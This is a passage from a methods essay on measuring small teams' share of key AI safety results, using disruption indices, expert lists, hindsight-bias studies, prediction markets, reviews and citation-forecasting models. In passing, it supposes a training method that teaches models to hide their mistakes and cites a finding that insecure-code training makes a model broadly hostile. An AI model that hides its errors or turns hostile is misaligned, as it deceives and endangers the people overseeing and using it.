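Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which argued that 1D misclassifies developmental papers as disruptive. Their main example is a 1995 paper in which Davis and others reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. Anderson and others had done the same with rubidium shortly before. Davis's group extended that work and shared in a Nobel Prize for it. Their paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on 1D.

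The paper scores −0.59 against Anderson's, its most-cited reference, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two lesser-known papers on magnetic and optical traps. Because 1D weights every reference equally, a few minor references can outweigh the one the paper mainly built on.

Minor references almost always push 1D up. A score against a reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers citing the scored paper also cite that reference. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 10. Even if all ten papers citing the reference also cite the paper, the score is (90 − 10) / 100, or 0.80. Long reference lists usually contain many minor references, and Lin, Yang and Wu found that 1D rose with list length when they held team size constant. They found no such consistent trend in the standard index.

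Lin, Yang and Wu also questioned the test on Nobel papers. Of 511 winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the standard index, and 106 of those 107 had positive scores on 1D. Prize-winning papers were common at both ends of the standard scale and rare in the middle. When Lin, Yang and Wu ignored the sign and used only the distance from zero, the standard index's result on this test rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. So part of 1D's advantage comes from giving high scores to important papers at both ends of the standard scale.

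Huang and Xie define a second version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references, but every result they report uses equal weights. Lin, Yang and Wu give scores and approximate citation counts for four of the Davis paper's references. The four scores average about +0.3 unweighted and about −0.3 when weighted by citations. Repeating the comparison of team sizes with the weighted version might settle part of the dispute by showing whether large teams' lead on 1D depends on less-cited references.

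Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with equally long reference lists, without deleting anything. They used 9.4 million articles from 1900–2015 and counted citations up to 2025. They looked at papers with 20, 30 and 40 references, and in each group, papers by teams were more likely than papers by solo authors to be in the lowest-scoring 5 percent. The difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

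This is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, but weaker evidence that small teams produce more disruptive work, because it concerns only the bottom of the scale. A paper can score far from zero in either direction only if it has many citations relative to its number of references, so large teams could be over-represented at both ends. Testing this would require comparing, by team size, the share of papers in the most disruptive 5 percent among papers with the same number of references.

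### Whether science as a whole is becoming less disruptive

Researchers also disagree about how disruption has changed over time. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Petersen and colleagues attributed the decline to longer reference lists. In a simulated citation network, average scores fell as the lists grew, and the fall reversed once they held the lists at a constant length.

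Holst and others blamed the decline on records with no references. Such a record scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no references that later papers could also cite, and these records were more common in the early years. Park, Leahey and Funk answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that, with those records excluded, the average still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that the critics' data contained editorials, obituaries and children's books.

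*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Its co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, who have a position in the dispute. Some of the studies don't use citations, which makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to reference lists. The studies that don't report a decline include one that found AI research becoming more disruptive after 2014, although another study found AI patents becoming less disruptive.

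A study of AI safety doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it shouldn't compare raw scores from different years. If reference lists lengthen or a database improves, a fixed cut-off such as 0.2 will admit fewer papers each year. Ranking papers within their own year and research area keeps the number of disruptive papers steady, though it wouldn't remove differences in references between small and large teams.

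### Disruption scores in AI safety

Both sides of the dispute compare small and large teams across science, but neither tests whether small teams lose an advantage as a field grows. Testing this in AI safety would require measuring the gap between small and large teams in an area's early years and again later, and most of the field is too young for that.

If Lin, Li and Wu are right that disruption scores need ten years to settle, only papers from 2016 or earlier will have settled scores by the end of 2026. A ten-year window would cover the early years of robustness research but almost none of its rapid growth, which began around 2017. The conference corpus begins in 2019, so none of its safety papers is old enough. Huang and Xie's looser rule, which admits papers from before 2020, would keep nine of them.

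A five-year window would keep more papers. The 2017 version of the study by Wu, Wang and Evans reports a correlation of 0.78 between five-year and fifty-year scores, so early scores help predict later ones. But the choice of window changed the sign of the team-size effect in the regressions by Lin, Li and Wu. A small-team share based on five-year scores could reflect how quickly people notice a team's work as much as how disruptive it is.

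Missing references are an even harder problem, since many safety papers build on forum posts that catalogues leave out. If Y in the earlier example were a forum post and Z an ordinary paper, the catalogue would record only Z among the references of X, and X would score 0.29 instead of 0.05. X would look disruptive because the catalogue omitted the work it extended. If small teams rely on forum posts more than large teams do, their scores will be too high, and the error will shrink if the area later moves to conferences. The measured small-team share of disruptive papers would then fall even if the research hadn't changed.

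Excluding papers with few indexed references avoids the worst errors but discards much of the evidence. Huang and Xie lost 470 of their 1,939 recognised papers this way and through other gaps in the data. For the Turing Award, they lost 41 of 79. A safety study would probably lose an even larger share of its early conceptual work, where small teams should do best if the hypothesis is right.

A high disruption score also doesn't mean that a result matters for safety. Suppose researchers discover that a widely used training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Later papers would probably cite the discovery together with the method, which would give the discovery a low score. A paper that makes an existing supervision method work on more capable systems could score below zero even if it were among the most useful results of its year. Meanwhile, a paper that replaced a little-known technique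 in a small research area could score close to 1.

Judging importance by disruption would therefore build part of the hypothesis into the measure. If small teams tend to open new directions and large teams tend to develop them, small teams will have a high share of disruptive results even when the field most needs developmental work. It would be better to use the index to describe key results already chosen by other means. A researcher could report the small-team share separately for disruptive and developmental key results, comparing papers from the same area and year that have similar numbers of indexed references.

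The study should report the standard index and both versions of 1D. Someone who knows the area should also check each key result's references for missing predecessors. If the small-team share fell among disruptive results on all three measures, references and weighting would be unlikely to explain the fall. If the measures disagreed, the study would have no sound basis for choosing the one that fitted the hypothesis.

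## Expert lists, prizes and hindsight

Experts can judge the importance of results directly by compiling lists of key results, awarding prizes or choosing between results in a survey. They may recognise the value of a paper that few people cite. But they usually judge a result after seeing which ideas succeeded, and this affects their judgement.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of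 those groups.

One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814.

| Outcome | Average probability, outcome not given | Average probability, told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but false outcomes also seemed more likely to participants who were told them, so the effect didn't come only from noticing clues to the true outcome. Across six versions of the experiment, participants told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. In one version, participants who were told no outcome rated the relevance of British officers having "learned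 caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 out of 7 on average. Those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78.

Fischhoff then told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their likelihood ratings for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the ratings were 8.7 points higher. People had trouble setting aside what they knew, whether they were answering for themselves or guessing how someone else would answer.

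Later studies differ on the size of the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The other failure's result is described in almost the same words, so both may come from the same data. A study of AI safety should check its judges for hindsight bias, but shouldn't assume that they will be off by 10 points.

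### Hindsight, fame, delay and learning

Hindsight bias could lower the measured small-team share in an area's early years. Once everyone knows a result, it can seem obvious, and judges may give its discoverers too little credit for originality. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists patent evaluation among the practical settings where researchers have implicated the bias. If small teams made most of the surprising early discoveries, judges would undervalue their work and might miss a real decline in their share. But judges may also overrate early papers that resemble today's methods, which could raise the measured share of small or large teams, depending on who wrote those papers.

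Fame usually has the opposite effect on the trend. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) cites evidence that after a prize, the winners' earlier papers gain more citations and the topic grows faster. Recognition therefore leads to more recognition, even if the work is no better. Many famous early AI safety papers had few authors, while large companies now have the widest audience. Judges who rely on fame could overrate small teams in the early years and large teams in recent ones, which would exaggerate a decline in the small-team share.

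Delayed recognition, in which people notice a result only years later, can make the small-team share appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose small and large teams each produce ten important results in every period. Judges eventually recognise all 20, but after two years they have recognised eight from large teams and only four from small ones. The measured small-team share would then be 50 percent for an early period and 33 percent for one judged after two years. The apparent decline depends on small teams' results taking longer to be recognised, as Lin, Li and Wu argued they do. If large teams' results took longer, the small-team share would appear to rise.

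Judges can also change their minds for good reasons. Fischhoff's example is a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. After a third Gurkha victory, the judge has reason to put their chance of winning above 50 percent, since they have now won three of five. Similarly, if a supervision method that worked on small models later works on much larger ones, judges have learned something about its value. Revising their judgments in response could raise or lower the small-team share, and a study of which results turned out to matter should keep those revisions.

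A funder may instead want to know which projects looked like good bets at the time. Knowing the outcome, even accurately, makes this harder to judge, because a good bet can fail and a poor one can succeed.

### A list of 200 safety papers

The closest thing to an expert list of key AI safety results comes from two social science PhD students at Columbia University. Their post *What holds AI safety together?* describes a collection of 200 papers from 2015–2025, with 1,815 different authors from 363 institutions. They wanted it to represent what people in the field treat as its canon.

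The students built the list by hand. They started from landmark papers and looked for more on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and through Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four sources:

- LessWrong's "Best Of" pages on AI safety
- the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)
- Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard
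- the references in Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety

They used the list to study who works with whom. Their network links two people if they wrote a paper together, and a paper with *n* authors adds 1/√(*n* − 1) to each link between them. A two-author paper adds 1 to its only link, while a 51-author paper adds about 0.14 to each of 1,275 links. A solo paper adds no links, so the network is a poor guide to how much people working alone contribute.

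More than 95 percent of the authors were in a single connected group. Fewer than 10 percent listed more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter of authors ranked by how much they connected others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions but ranked well below leading universities as connectors. The students concluded that AI safety resembles a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

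One commenter thought 200 papers was too few, noting that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185. Adding papers from similar programmes would bring the list to perhaps 400–500. These programmes often borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that a larger collection would be an important check, planned to make one eventually, and promised to look into the fellowship affiliations. They had considered using measurable criteria from the start but worried that keywords would misrepresent a fragmented field.

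For the small-team share, the 200 papers are candidates for key results, while the larger collection could help supply the denominator of the representation ratio. Merging the two would leave no separate list of key results.

Another commenter objected that the selection rule picked papers a few communities treat as canon, and that this shaped the conclusions. The commenter recommended analysing citations as well, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one paper on the list, has about 5,000 citations. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions, which was why they had asked for feedback. They had decided against using citations because they found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age and because a citation may be praise or criticism.

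How a paper reaches the list also depends on its age. A textbook can't cite papers published after it, and a syllabus may take a year or two to catch up, so the newest papers probably depend more than older ones on social media and searches for well-known people. A fall in the small-team share at the end of the period could come from this change in selection.

Nobody appears to have published a count of authors per paper for the list. Its 200 papers have 1,815 authors, or about 9.1 per paper, and the true average must be at least that because some people wrote more than one paper. This is about twice the recent average for computer science papers on arXiv. But a few very long author lists may have raised the average, so the typical paper on the list could still come from a small team.

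The students' list is public, so anyone could look up the author counts and calculate a small-team share for each year. With only about 18 papers a year on average, the yearly shares would be very uncertain.

### Choosing between two discoveries

A list gives every result equal weight. One way to rank the results is to show experts two at a time and ask which matters more. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen did this with Nobel-winning discoveries for a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*.

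According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries, about 15 each. A physicist might have to choose between the discovery of the neutron and the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The blog Nanopolitan (2018) points out that Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by when scientists made it, not by when it won the prize.

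They then scored each decade by the probability that respondents would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade, as Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder*. Physics scored highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, but there was no clear trend within the second half.

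Such surveys can compare work by teams of very different sizes. UnHerd quotes Collison and Nielsen contrasting Ernest Rutherford's 1911 paper on the atomic nucleus, which had one author, with the two 2012 papers on the Higgs particle, which had about a thousand each. A physicist can choose between the discoveries without adjusting for how many colleagues might cite them.

The usual way to turn choices like these into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, applied it to citation analysis. They trace it to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry and to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 proposal for rating chess players. The model gives each item *i* a positive strength *s*(*i*). The probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

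*P*(*i* over *j*) = *s*(*i*) / (*s*(*i*) + *s*(*j*))

Suppose 30 judges compare results A and B, and 20 prefer A. Another 30 compare B and C, and 20 prefer B. Both preferences are two to one, so A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C. Only the ratios matter, so we can set C's strength to 1.

| Comparison | Strengths | Predicted preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 2 | 4/6 = 67% |
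| B and C | 2 and 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| A and C | 4 and 1 | 4/5 = 80% |

Nobody compared A with C, but the model predicts that 80 percent of judges would prefer A. Judges therefore don't have to compare every pair. A list of 200 papers has 19,900 possible pairs, but in a survey the size of Collison and Nielsen's, each paper would appear in about 14 comparisons. A study could then rank the papers within each period by strength, count the top fifth as key results and calculate what share of them came from small teams.

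If judges did compare A with C and only half preferred A, the model would fit badly, possibly because the judges weren't all using the same standard. The model assumes a single scale of importance, which may not exist in a field whose schools of thought disagree about which problems matter.

Pairwise comparison also doesn't remove biases that the judges share. One early Nobel Prize went to a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys, and modern physicists rated it poorly. They may have been right about its importance to physics, but their choices reflect what physics later became. Judges may also prefer a discovery because they recognise it, so a survey should let them say they don't know one of the two.

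### Prize delay and young fields

Collison and Nielsen's series stops at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committee had honoured only three physics discoveries made since 1990, too few to score the 1990s. They thought the shortage suggested that physics had slowed down. Clancy gives another possible explanation, that the committee is working through a backlog of older discoveries before the discoverers die, but doubts it because recent work still wins when the committee thinks it important enough. For example, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, less than a decade after their main discoveries.

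The wait for a Nobel Prize has grown. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of Nobel-winning papers in the sciences were less than 20 years old when they won, by Clancy's calculation. By 2015 the share was closer to half. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that after 1985, about 60 percent of physics prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 52 percent in chemistry and 49 percent in medicine. The average wait in chemistry over the past decade was 30 years, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*.

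If prizes came 20 years after the result, a safety result from 2019 would win a prize in 2039. Prizes given now would go mostly to an area's earliest work, and a study couldn't fairly compare that work with recent papers that had not yet had a chance to win.

The delay between a discovery and its prize may be especially long in a young field. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compared Nobel-winning discoveries that scientists observed before they understood them with discoveries that theory had predicted. The committee took more than twice as long to reward the first kind. A field without agreed concepts probably makes many such discoveries. Researchers reported adversarial examples before they could explain them well. If small teams make more of these puzzling early observations, their work would take longer to appear on a prize list.

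Prize rules can also favour small teams. A Nobel Prize in science can go to at most three people, and Knight Science Journalism suggests that choosing three has become harder as more discoveries are made by groups. A committee might pass over or postpone work with no obvious leaders. Counting prize-winners instead of authors would make the problem worse, because every prize would look like the work of three people or fewer, even though winning papers often have more authors.

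Computer science also receives few prestigious prizes for its size, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who ranked the top 99 of about 2,700 international science prizes. Only three of the 99 were for early-career researchers. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn began work in 1973 on the rules that let computers on different networks communicate, but did not win the Turing Award for it until 2005.

Prizes contain information that citations lack. Agarwal and colleagues found that Nobel and Turing winners were rarely among the most-cited 1 percent of researchers in their fields. But prizes are too few and come too late to show whether small teams' share of key AI safety results has recently fallen.

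### Repeated judgements of the same idea

Asking experts directly avoids the wait for prizes, but the same expert may give a different answer a few weeks later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in the participant's area. The paper's idea was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would return.

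Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite the study's title, this rise was not statistically significant, so the average may not have changed. There is better evidence that individual ratings were inconsistent. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

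The weight participants gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. This suggests that their ratings were noisy but their idea of good research stayed roughly the same. Averaging reduces the noise. If the errors were independent, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.81.

The repeated idea also helped show that an apparent improvement in the AI-generated ideas was false. Between rounds, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first round, but the repeated idea's score rose even more. The improvement disappeared once the researchers subtracted each participant's change in rating for the repeated idea.

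A study of AI safety could likewise include some of the same papers in every round of judging. If judges became equally generous to all papers, more papers would pass a fixed cut-off such as 8 out of 10, but the judges' choices between two papers wouldn't change. It would be worse if judges became more generous to only one kind of work, such as large experiments, so the repeated papers should include conceptual and experimental work from both small and large teams.

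### Hidden authors, counterfactual questions and rival judges

Hiding authors' names should reduce the effect of fame. Judges could read a short summary of each result in a standard format, with no title, names, employers or number of authors. This would work best for obscure papers. Most safety researchers would recognise *Constitutional AI* from a two-sentence summary, and a description of a very large experiment would suggest a well-funded team. Researchers running the study could ask judges which papers they recognised, then compare the small-team share with and without the judgements of those papers. Hiding names wouldn't remove hindsight bias, because the judges would still know which ideas had succeeded.

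Another approach is to judge a result by its counterfactual importance, or how much later the field would have reached it without the team's work. A brilliant paper might score low if another group was about to publish the same thing. Funders should care about this, because paying for a result that would have arrived next month anyway achieves little. The effect on the small-team share is hard to predict. Small teams might score well for working on questions nobody else was studying, and large laboratories for running experiments nobody else could afford.

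Counterfactual questions are also especially open to hindsight bias, since a known result can seem to have been inevitable. Asking judges to ignore what they know would probably do little, since it made only a small difference in Fischhoff's second experiment. Fischhoff's retrospective reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Judges could read reviews, research agendas and forum discussions from before the result appeared. They could also look for similar results that other teams published soon afterwards, which would be firmer evidence than guessing what the field would have done.

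Including judges from rival schools would address the disagreement over what matters, but the average of their answers would depend on how many judges each school supplies. Suppose small teams produced 80 percent of the key results chosen by judges who favour conceptual work, and 40 percent of those chosen by judges who favour experiments. If each school supplies half the panel, averaging the judges' shares gives 60 percent. If judges who favour experiments make up three-quarters of a later panel, the average falls to 50 percent, even though neither school has changed its mind and the research may be no different.

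This could easily happen in a growing field. If most newcomers do experiments, a random sample of researchers will contain more experimenters each year. The study should fix each school's weight in advance and report the small-team share separately for each school. The schools can disagree about the level of that share and still both provide evidence of a decline, as they would if the conceptual judges' figure fell from 80 to 60 percent and the experimenters' from 40 to 20.

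## Judging importance before the outcome is known

Researchers can keep hindsight bias out of experts' first judgements by asking them which results they think are important before the outcome is known. Asking experts to ignore an outcome they already know does little good. The researchers store the answers with a date and score them years later.

The stored answers must not change. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) makes this the central rule of its method for testing research questions. Once evaluators can see later work, nobody may edit a question, and any correction has to go into a new version. Otherwise, edits gradually bring the question closer to what the evaluators have since learned, and it ends up describing the later work instead of predicting it.

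Forecasting markets, yearly reviews and language models can all supply dated judgements.

### Forecasts of what will seem significant

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, set up a market called *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was most significant?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Traders predicted which work Pfau would later think had contributed most to AI alignment and safety. Papers and forum posts were both eligible.

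In a copy of the market from 15 December 2024, the leading option had 18 percent, but its name is missing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, had 15 percent, and *Discovering Agents* had 14 percent. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with five authors, and *Constitutional AI*, with 51, each had 6 percent.

Of the nine works named in the copy, six link to forum posts and have combined odds of 44 percent, while the other three link to papers and have combined odds of 13 percent. Some of the posts also exist as papers, but a study limited to catalogued papers could still have missed much of what these traders expected Pfau to value.

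The market had only 11 traders, so one person with a strong opinion could have moved the odds a long way. The copy also dates from about two years after the newest eligible work, so its odds are a late judgement. Prices from the market's first weeks would be more useful. Because the copy predates Pfau's decision, it has no result to score the traders against.

Pfau was the only judge, which is a weakness, as a second Manifold market shows. In it, 22 traders bet on whether, in 2025, Pfau would want the field to focus more on aligning AI systems that automate AI research than on any other problem. On 9 January 2025, the market probability of Yes was 52 percent. Pfau later resolved the question as No, partly because interpretability seemed able to absorb more researchers, but found the decision very hard and thought No only marginally better.

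A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The traders' 52 percent gets 0.52², or 0.27, which is slightly worse. But Pfau's own answer was close to a coin toss, and the Brier score counts it as 0, a definite No.

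Vague wording causes similar trouble. Pfau guessed that 66 percent of AI questions on Manifold were significantly ambiguous, compared with 33 percent on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Questions about checkable events avoid most of this ambiguity. In Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), 25 forecasters gave a 31 percent chance of Yes. The question resolved as No within two months, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.10. However, whether someone wins a prize within a few months is weak evidence of which research will matter in five years.

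Traders in a prediction market could estimate, for each paper, the chance that a named panel will count it as a key result in 2032. These forecasts would be relevant to importance, and they could be checked against the panel's choices. Suppose three small-team papers stand at 60, 30 and 10 percent and two large-team papers at 50 percent each. The traders then expect one key result from small teams and one from large teams, a small-team share of 50 percent. Repeating the market each year under the same rules would produce a series of dated forecasts.

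### Yearly reviews as dated lists

The yearly *Shallow review of technical AI safety* covers far more work than a market can. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and arranged about 800 links by research agenda. The list shows what informed people thought was worth including at the time. The reviewers also track work that didn't succeed, which a list compiled years later would probably omit.

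Being one of 800 links in the review is weak evidence that a result is important, so the review is more useful for finding candidates than for identifying key results. Arb Research also deliberately leaves out security, resilience, misuse, policy and most work on restraining what AI systems can do.

Successive editions are similar enough to compare. The 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, describes each agenda under fixed headings, including the people involved, the estimated number of full-time staff, the year's outputs, critiques and funding. The 2025 edition gives the number of papers for each agenda. Under *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, for example, it lists 33 papers on reverse-engineering models, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting latent knowledge.

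A researcher could match the agendas across editions, look up who wrote each listed output, and calculate the small-team share for each agenda and year. The staff estimates would help show whether the share fell most in the agendas that grew fastest, though some 2023 entries have a question mark instead of an estimate. The researcher should report separately on agendas that appear in every edition, because the reviewers can merge categories or change their scope.

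The reviews concentrate on new outputs, so a valuable paper from 2023 may be missing from the 2025 list only because it is too old. Giving today's judges the outputs listed in 2023 and asking which mattered is a better test of importance than checking which reappear in later editions. The researcher should work from copies saved when each edition came out, since authors can edit online posts.

Some dated lists are much more selective. The blog *AI Safety at the Frontier* has a paper of the month, which for February 2025 was one showing that training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly hostile to people. Twelve papers a year are closer to a list of key results, but the blog mainly covers machine-learning papers and so includes few conceptual forum posts.

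### Language models that predict citations

Nobody can go back and ask experts in 2021 what they thought of that year's papers. A prediction system trained only on information from 2021 might serve as a substitute.

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can forecast research. They collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, used the first year for training and tested the systems on the second. They fixed author information, such as earlier citation counts, as of each paper's publication date.

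| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Write a coming paper's title and abstract from its main references | 5.86 out of 10 for similarity to the real one |
| Predict the first author's coauthors | 0.49 (1 is a perfect ranking) |
| Predict which earlier work a team will build on | 0.15 (1 is a perfect ranking) |
| Predict which earlier papers others will cite together with a new one | 0.38 (1 is a perfect ranking) |
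| Predict citations in the first 12 months | Rank correlation of 0.53 |
| Predict changes in the popularity of topics | Correlation of 0.61 |
| Predict changes in the popularity of pairs of topics | Correlation of 0.57 |

The citation task is the most relevant to importance. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, so 0.53 is useful but far from reliable. Papers averaged fewer than six citations after a year, and the best system's typical error was 4.3.

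Knowing who wrote a paper improved predictions only slightly. Predictions from the title and abstract alone scored 0.46. Adding the text of the paper's main references and its authors' earlier work raised the score to 0.50, and adding citation counts and other measures of reputation raised it to 0.51. A study could therefore hide the authors from a prediction system without losing much accuracy.

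Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, predicted citations over a longer period from only a paper's title, abstract and publication date. For papers from early 2021, the predicted and actual rankings by five-year citations had a correlation of 0.62. The correlation was 0.47 for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers.

They also compared their system with general-purpose language models on 62,555 papers from early 2024. Its predictions of two-year citations had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ranking, versus 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 5 percent of papers it ranked highest received 37 percent of all the citations, versus 23 percent for GPT-4o's top 5 percent.

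These scores cover research well beyond AI safety, and both systems learned to predict citations. If large teams collect extra citations for reasons other than quality, a system that predicts citations well will also give their papers higher scores. A study could best use the predictions as forecasts of attention, recorded with their dates, and compare them with experts' judgements.

### How later knowledge leaks into a test

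A historical test works only if the judge has no information from after the chosen date. This is hard to ensure when the judge is a language model. A researcher can give the model only papers from before 2021 and tell it to answer as if it were 2020, but its training data may include papers from 2024.

The MIRAI test may have a leak of this kind. Li and Jacobson trained their predictor only on citations that existed by 2021, but they first converted the titles and abstracts into numbers with a much newer language model. That model's training data may have included later work that discussed those papers.

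Mao tried to measure such leaks in astronomy with a method called historical backtesting. A system generates research questions using only papers from before a cutoff date. The evaluator freezes the questions, searches a separate collection of later papers, and has a judge decide whether those papers answered each question, made progress on it or did not address it. The judge separately decides whether each question's premise held up.

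One frozen question was whether the unusually low amount of water measured on the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artefact of the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had found that it was an artefact, so the question counts as answered and its premise as refuted.

With a cutoff at the end of 2020, Mao compared 125 questions from each of several sources.

| Source of the questions | Taken up by later papers | Answered | Premise refuted |
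|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts between papers, worded by a language model | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Conflicts between papers, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random papers, worded by a template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

A simple program found the conflicts between papers, such as one reporting a substance on a planet and another failing to detect it. The language model working alone generated broad questions on active topics, and nearly everyone went on to study them but few people settled them. The wording of its questions was also the closest to that of the later papers, so knowledge of those papers may have leaked into the model.

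Mao then compared cutoffs of 2010, 2015 and 2020 with a cutoff of 2024. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so it could have included what followed the earlier cutoffs but not the last one. The model's questions were answered about equally often in both cases, 14.7 and 16.0 percent of the time, so leaked knowledge had little effect on this measure. Leakage is probably a bigger problem when a model ranks named papers, because its training data may include later praise for them.

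Metadata can also reveal later outcomes. One of Mao's comparison methods built questions from the most-cited papers published before 2021, but it used present-day citation counts, so it favoured papers that people later found important. A safety study could easily make the same mistake by using today's citation counts to choose the papers for a panel to judge from the standpoint of 2021.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, measured a different leak, in search systems that learn from earlier searches. A tester may restrict such a system to old documents but forget that its memory contains searches made after the test date. They ran each search twice, once with memory of past searches only (*P*) and once with later searches available too (*F*). The hindsight gain is the difference in score:

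*HG* = *m*(*F*) − *m*(*P*)

Here *m* is the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results. In all 12 main comparisons, the gain was between 2.62 and 5.24 percentage points.

Including later searches in a system's memory can also hide the harm that memory does. Suppose a system finds 80 percent of the relevant documents without memory, 70 percent with past searches and 74 percent with later searches included. Memory of past searches lowers the result by 10 points, but a test that includes later searches shows a drop of only 6. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, including later searches hid between 33 and 48 percent of the harm done by one kind of memory. When they simulated a helpful kind, including later searches overstated its benefit by 4.11 to 9.58 points.

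The same subtraction would work for the small-team share. A researcher could have one language model rank the papers of 2021 twice, first with only documents from that time and then with later reviews and citations added. If the small-team share of the top-ranked papers fell from 50 to 42 percent, the later documents would have lowered it by 8 percentage points. This method would not detect the effect of knowledge already in the model, because that knowledge affects both rankings. Zhou and colleagues expressly leave it out of their measure.

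Only predictions about events that haven't happened yet rule out any leak of the answers to the system making them. Mao froze 200 questions on 17 August 2026 and will score them, no earlier than 2031, against papers from 2027 to 2030. Li and Jacobson published lists of the twenty papers from April 2025 to April 2026 that their system predicts will have the most impact over five years.

### What models remember

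One proposal scores a paper's importance by how accurately language models answer questions about it, on the theory that important papers appear more often in training data. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, covering their titles, authors, methods and places of publication.

The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with citations. The model with the strongest correlation answered 32 percent of the questions correctly for papers with no citations and 42 percent for papers with at least 500. The correlation was 0.19 for 2024 papers, which had few citations when the models were trained, so the models were not just repeating citation counts from their training data.

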